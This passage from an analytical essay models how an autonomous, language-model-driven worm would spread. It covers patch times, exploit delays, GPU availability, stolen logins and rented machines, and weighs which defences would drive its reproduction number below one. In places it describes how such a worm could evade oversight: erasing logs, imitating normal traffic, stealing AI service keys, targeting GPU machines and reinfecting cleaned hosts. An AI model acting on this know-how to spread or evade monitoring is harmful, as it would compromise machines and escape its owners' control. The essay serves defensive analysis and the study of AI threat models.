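The formula assumes that a machine with one open vulnerability is no more likely than others to have a second. But an owner who ignores one update will often ignore the next. If the same 5% of machines had all 20 vulnerabilities open, only 5% would be exposed, instead of 64%. In a milder case, where each vulnerability is open with probability 40% on a tenth of the machines and 1.1% on the rest, the average is still 5%, but the exposed share is 28%.

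So the independent model probably overstates how many machines are exposed. It may not overstate R by as much, because owners who ignore updates are probably also slow to remove the worm, so infections would last longer on the machines it can reach.

Vulnerabilities also cluster in time, since a flaw in a widely used system exposes many machines on the same day. This leaves the long-run average of s unchanged but makes s swing widely. If a new flaw affects every machine and owners patch at a constant rate, taking 30 days on average, the exposed share jumps to 100% and takes 113 days to fall to 2.3%. A worm that fast would infect nearly every machine long before then, even if R had been below 1 the day before the flaw became public.

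### How long vulnerabilities stay open

Verizon's yearly data breach report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that a US government catalogue lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before.

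The model needs a mean, though, and a median says nothing about the slowest owners. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives more detail, based on over a billion patching records. For critical vulnerabilities in the same catalogue, these shares of affected machines were still open in 2025:

| Time since listing | Still open |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 85% |
| 7 days | 63% |
| 21 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 12% |

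The mean open time, τ, is the area under this curve. The first 90 days contribute about 27 days. If the last 12% stay open for another year on average, they add 43 more. That brings τ to about 70 days and, at w = 2, doubles the exposed share to 32%. Qualys gives an average of 21 days, presumably because it leaves out vulnerabilities that are still open. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a similar estimate of the slow tail from British authorities, who said in 2023 that 10% of devices might still be unpatched after four months.

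Abbasi (2026) reports for Qualys, in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, that 35% of known-exploited vulnerabilities were still open after 28 days in 2025, up from 27% a year earlier. The median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. Abbasi concludes that people work as fast as before but have far more to patch, since the number of cases rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Part of that increase comes from Qualys covering more organisations. Qualys also sells tools that automate patching, so it has an interest in concluding that people can't keep up.

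### How soon attackers use them

A worm can't use a vulnerability until it has a working exploit. If it gets one d days after the vulnerability is published and owners patch at a constant rate, only a share e^(−d/τ) of the affected machines is still unpatched by then, so wτ in the formula becomes wτe^(−d/τ).

*Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) reports that Google's threat researchers measured an average of 63 days between a patch's release and the first known exploitation in 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the 2025 average at minus seven days, meaning that attackers often struck before a patch existed. With w = 2 and τ = 30 days, a fixed delay of 63 days would leave 2% of machines exposed, compared with 15% with no delay. Real delays vary widely, so the true difference is smaller.

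Once attackers need only days, getting faster helps them mainly against owners who patch quickly. Cutting the delay from a week to nothing raises the exposed share from 12% to 15% when τ is 30 days, but from 0.4% to 2.2% when τ is four days.

Estimates of how much attackers have sped up depend heavily on the method. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses data from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median time to exploitation falls from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. If those are the years of disclosure, part of the fall is an artefact, because attackers have had eight years to exploit a vulnerability from 2018 for the first time but only a few months for one from 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) avoids this problem by following every vulnerability for the same length of time. *Certifying Ghosts* also warns that its data don't prove AI caused the acceleration.

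Averages can mislead here too. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reviews a study of 3,164 vulnerabilities with public attack code, which appeared after a median of two days but a mean of 91. Results also depend on which vulnerabilities are studied. Qualys tracked 52 prominent ones and found that attackers had used half of them before disclosure. Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, studied all the vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 and found that attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication.

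Attacks before disclosure usually hit few targets. An earlier study reviewed in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used secretly for 312 days on average. Once they became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A worm that relies on published information, like the one in the Toronto experiment, can start using a flaw only after it is published. A worm that could find unknown flaws by itself would be harder to stop. If it could use every flaw a week before the patch came out, 3.8% of machines would be exposed at w = 2 even if all owners patched instantly.

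### How many appear on each machine

The value of w is harder to find, because the published counts are for whole organisations. According to CISO Platform, the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 known-exploited vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11 a year earlier, an increase that SecurityWeek (2026) reports as about 50%. Some of these vulnerabilities need a person to click on something, so a worm can't use them. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that 62% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the second quarter of 2026 needed no user action.

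That leaves about ten per organisation. If each affected one machine in five, which is a guess, w would be 2. An adaptive worm could also use the far more numerous vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited before. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of those published. Most of the rest are probably hard to exploit or of little value, but a worm could still try them if its attempts required no money or effort from its author.

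### Whether vulnerabilities run out

If software contained a limited number of flaws, finding and fixing them would eventually lower w. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether this happens. Eric Rescorla, who had tracked the OpenSSL flaw, argued in 2004 that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery in a given program. If the rate was constant, the effort spent finding flaws would not have made software noticeably safer.

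Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in 2006 by studying seven and a half years of the OpenBSD operating system. They separated flaws in the original code from those that developers added later, and found that people reported fewer original flaws over time. But the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of an original flaw was at least 2.6 years.

AI systems may speed this up. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release of the Firefox browser. Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. It points out that the model found no flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests there are no hidden flaws that only stronger models could discover. This gives the claim some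 support, but later searches of the same code are needed to show whether few flaws remain.

Even a finite stock of flaws refills if developers keep adding them. Suppose they add 50 a year to a program and researchers find 10% of the stock each year. The stock settles at 500, where additions and discoveries balance. If AI raises the discovery rate to 20%, researchers at first find flaws at a rate of 100 a year. The stock then shrinks towards 250, losing half of the excess in about three and a half years, and discoveries fall back towards 50 a year.

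In the long run, people find flaws as fast as developers add them, however good the search tools are. A smaller stock hurts attackers who rely on undisclosed flaws, but for a worm that uses published ones, w falls permanently only if developers release fewer flaws, for example by having AI check code before release. Mozilla warns that the opposite could happen if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

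### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

In April 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier on Security, 2026). By June, the same blog's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws found in Anthropic's wider programme had been patched.

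The figures have improved since, but the backlog has grown. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and Openwall (2026) has a copy of the May figures.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

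Maintainers released about three patches a day over these months, while Anthropic reported 21 flaws a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived. Some reports are false alarms, so the true backlog is smaller. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but its detailed list had only 202. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, 91.5% were critical or high severity in the model's ratings, compared with 51.3% in the maintainers' ratings.

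A patch can help a worm at first, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals the flaw. The British authorities found that attack code is usually available on criminal forums within a week of a patch. Every flaw that AI finds and maintainers fix therefore adds to w when the patch comes out. Releasing fixes together limits the harm, because a user closes all 271 Firefox flaws by installing one update.

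Attackers have so far made little visible use of the flaws that researchers discovered with AI tools. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Kutscher likewise doesn't consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI. But these figures come from a period when people still directed most attacks, so they are weak evidence about what an adaptive worm would use.

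*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time needed to fix flaws. The model supports this. If AI doubles w from 2 to 4, owners have to cut τ from 30 to 15 days to keep the exposed share at 15%. AI that only finds flaws makes owners worse off for years. AI that also writes, tests and installs the fixes could lower τ by a larger factor than it raises w, but τ seems to have been rising in 2025.

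### Removing a slow worm

Owners can also bring R below 1 by removing copies of the worm sooner, which is much easier if it spreads slowly. The Toronto worm's K was only about 0.7 a day. The next table gives the longest average time a machine can stay infected if the worm is still to die out.

| Exposed share | Worm with K = 0.7 a day | Worm as fast as Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 62 days | 1 day |
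| 15% | 9.5 days | 3.7 hours |
| 30% | 4.8 days | 1.9 hours |
| 64% | 2.2 days | 52 minutes |

If 15% of machines are exposed, owners have more than a week to remove a worm this slow. Owners notice human intruders almost that quickly. In the cases that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, according to Kutscher. SecurityWeek puts the median at 146 days in 2015. If infections lasted 14 days, R would be about 1.5, and noticing and removing the worm a week sooner would end the outbreak. But the median for espionage was 122 days, and an adaptive worm that went unnoticed for that long would have an R of about 13.

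A worm that attacks machines all the time gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose that each attempted attack has a probability p of causing defenders to remove the copy that made it. That copy makes 1/p attempts on average. If a share s of its targets is exposed and an attempt on an exposed machine yields a new copy with probability q, then

R = sq/p

The threshold doesn't depend on the worm's speed, as was also true when Sellke and colleagues counted probes. The worm dies out if an attempt by a copy is more likely to lead to that copy's removal than to a new infection. In Toronto, 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and 88% of those led to a working copy, so q was about 0.39. Defenders would have to catch a copy in only about 6% of its attempts at s = 15%, but in 25% at s = 64%.

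Guan and colleagues saw several patterns that monitoring software could look for, such as regular connections to unusual ports and the same login tried on machine after machine. But they warn that an attacker could have the worm erase logs or imitate normal traffic. They also expect faster hardware and better models to speed up the spread. At an exposed share of 15%, a tenfold rise in K to 7 a day would cut the time owners have from 9.5 days to 23 hours.

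### Machines that can run the model

An adaptive worm also needs somewhere to run its language model. In Air and colleagues' tests, the smaller models needed one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and the largest needed two. Only five of the 33 machines in Toronto counted as GPU machines, and copies on the others relied on a model running elsewhere.

If computing power limits the worm, its growth depends on how many new GPU machines each captured one leads to. Let K_G be the number of infections a day that one GPU can support when every machine is open, and g the share of GPU machines in the pool. The reproduction number for GPU machines is then

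R_G = K_G · s · g/γ

The Toronto runs averaged two GPUs, which together supported about 3.3 new infections a day during the first five days, so K_G was roughly 1.6. With s and g both at 15% and infections lasting 14 days, R_G is about 0.5, so the worm would run out of computing power. Each infected GPU machine would still lead to three or four new infections, counting machines with and without GPUs.

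Defenders can therefore concentrate on a second, smaller pool, the GPU machines. Patching and monitoring these first, and blocking requests from machines that don't need to reach them, would lower R_G without changing the rest of the network. This protection is weaker if the worm can identify which machines have GPUs. If it attacked only those, g would effectively be 1 and R_G about 3.4.

The hardware requirement is also falling. In Air and colleagues' tests, a model that ran on one GPU copied itself more often than an older one that needed two. Guan and colleagues add that a future worm could steal access keys for commercial AI services from infected machines, making it less dependent on captured GPUs. The provider could cancel those keys, which would give defenders a way to disrupt the worm that they didn't have against the Toronto worm.

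### Routes that patching doesn't close

Kutscher reports that attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) gives Verizon's figures as 31% for vulnerabilities and another 13% for stolen or misused passwords. Human attackers carried out these intrusions, and a worm can't necessarily use every route they did, though it can try passwords.

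Let p₀ be the share of machines that a worm can enter without a software flaw. The exposed share is then

s = 1 − (1 − p₀)e^(−wτ)

Even with instant patching, s can't fall below p₀. If p₀ is above γ/K, patching alone can't stop the worm at any speed.

Verizon's data suggest that p₀ could be large. Companies took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions that Verizon's contributors had found in outside suppliers' cloud accounts. If they fixed them at a constant rate, the mean time to fix one would be about a year. If such a fault appeared on each machine only once in five years, about 17% of machines would have one at any given time. To stop a worm with a K of 0.7 a day, owners would then have to remove infections within about eight days on average, even if every software flaw were patched immediately.

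Stolen logins are worse because the worm creates this exposure itself. A password taken from one machine may open others that are fully patched, until someone changes it. If the logins stolen from each infected machine let the worm infect an average of 0.5 machines it would not otherwise have reached, R rises by 0.5. Software updates don't lower that part of R, but changing passwords after every infection does, as does requiring a second proof of identity.

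The same logins can let the worm return to a machine its owner has just cleaned. An adaptive worm could also return through a different vulnerability from the one the owner closed. If half of all cleaned machines are reinfected immediately, the average infection in effect lasts twice as long and R doubles. Malware can also survive the cleaning itself. According to Kutscher, Brickstorm, a program spies use on network devices, routinely survives restarts and standard repairs and has stayed undetected for almost 400 days.

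An attacker can also rent computers. A rented machine that runs the worm has no vulnerability to close and no owner who wants to clean it. Suppose that such machines cause c new infections a day, whatever the number already infected. The number of infected machines then changes by

dI/dt = c + (Ks − γ)I

and when R is below 1, it settles at

I = c/(γ(1 − R))

With one such infection a day and an average duration of 14 days, there are 28 infected machines at R = 0.5 and 140 at R = 0.9. Below the threshold the outbreak stays small, but it can't die out while the rented machines are running.

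### What action against the attacker adds

Arresting the attacker or closing the rented accounts sets c to zero but leaves R unchanged. If R is below 1, the remaining infections then die out. At R = 0.9, the formula for random extinction predicts that the infections on the 140 machines would take about 15 months on average to die out. If R is above 1, setting c to zero makes almost no difference once the worm is established, because the existing copies produce more infections than the attacker does.

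| Action | What it changes in the model | Effect on an adaptive worm without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting the person who releases it | c, and the number of later releases | existing copies continue |
| Blocking the operator's updates | stops the operator from raising s or K | none, because the worm finds new ways in by itself |
| Taking over control servers | raises γ if they can order copies to delete themselves | none, because there are no such servers |
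| Closing rented computers and AI accounts | c and K | slows only the copies that use them |

Blocking Conficker's domain names worked because only its operator could give it new ways to spread. An adaptive worm finds new ways to spread in public information that defenders also need.

Arrests can still prevent outbreaks. With an R of 1.5 and infections of random length, one release from a single machine has a one in three chance of causing an outbreak. With five independent releases, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Catching the attacker after the first failure would avoid most of that risk, if nobody else releases a similar worm.

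According to Guan and colleagues, once such a worm is established, there is no single point that anyone could take offline, because it runs its models on many captured machines. Removing the model from public download sites would not help much either. In Air and colleagues' tests, a few copies of the worm downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but most took it directly from the machine they were already on.
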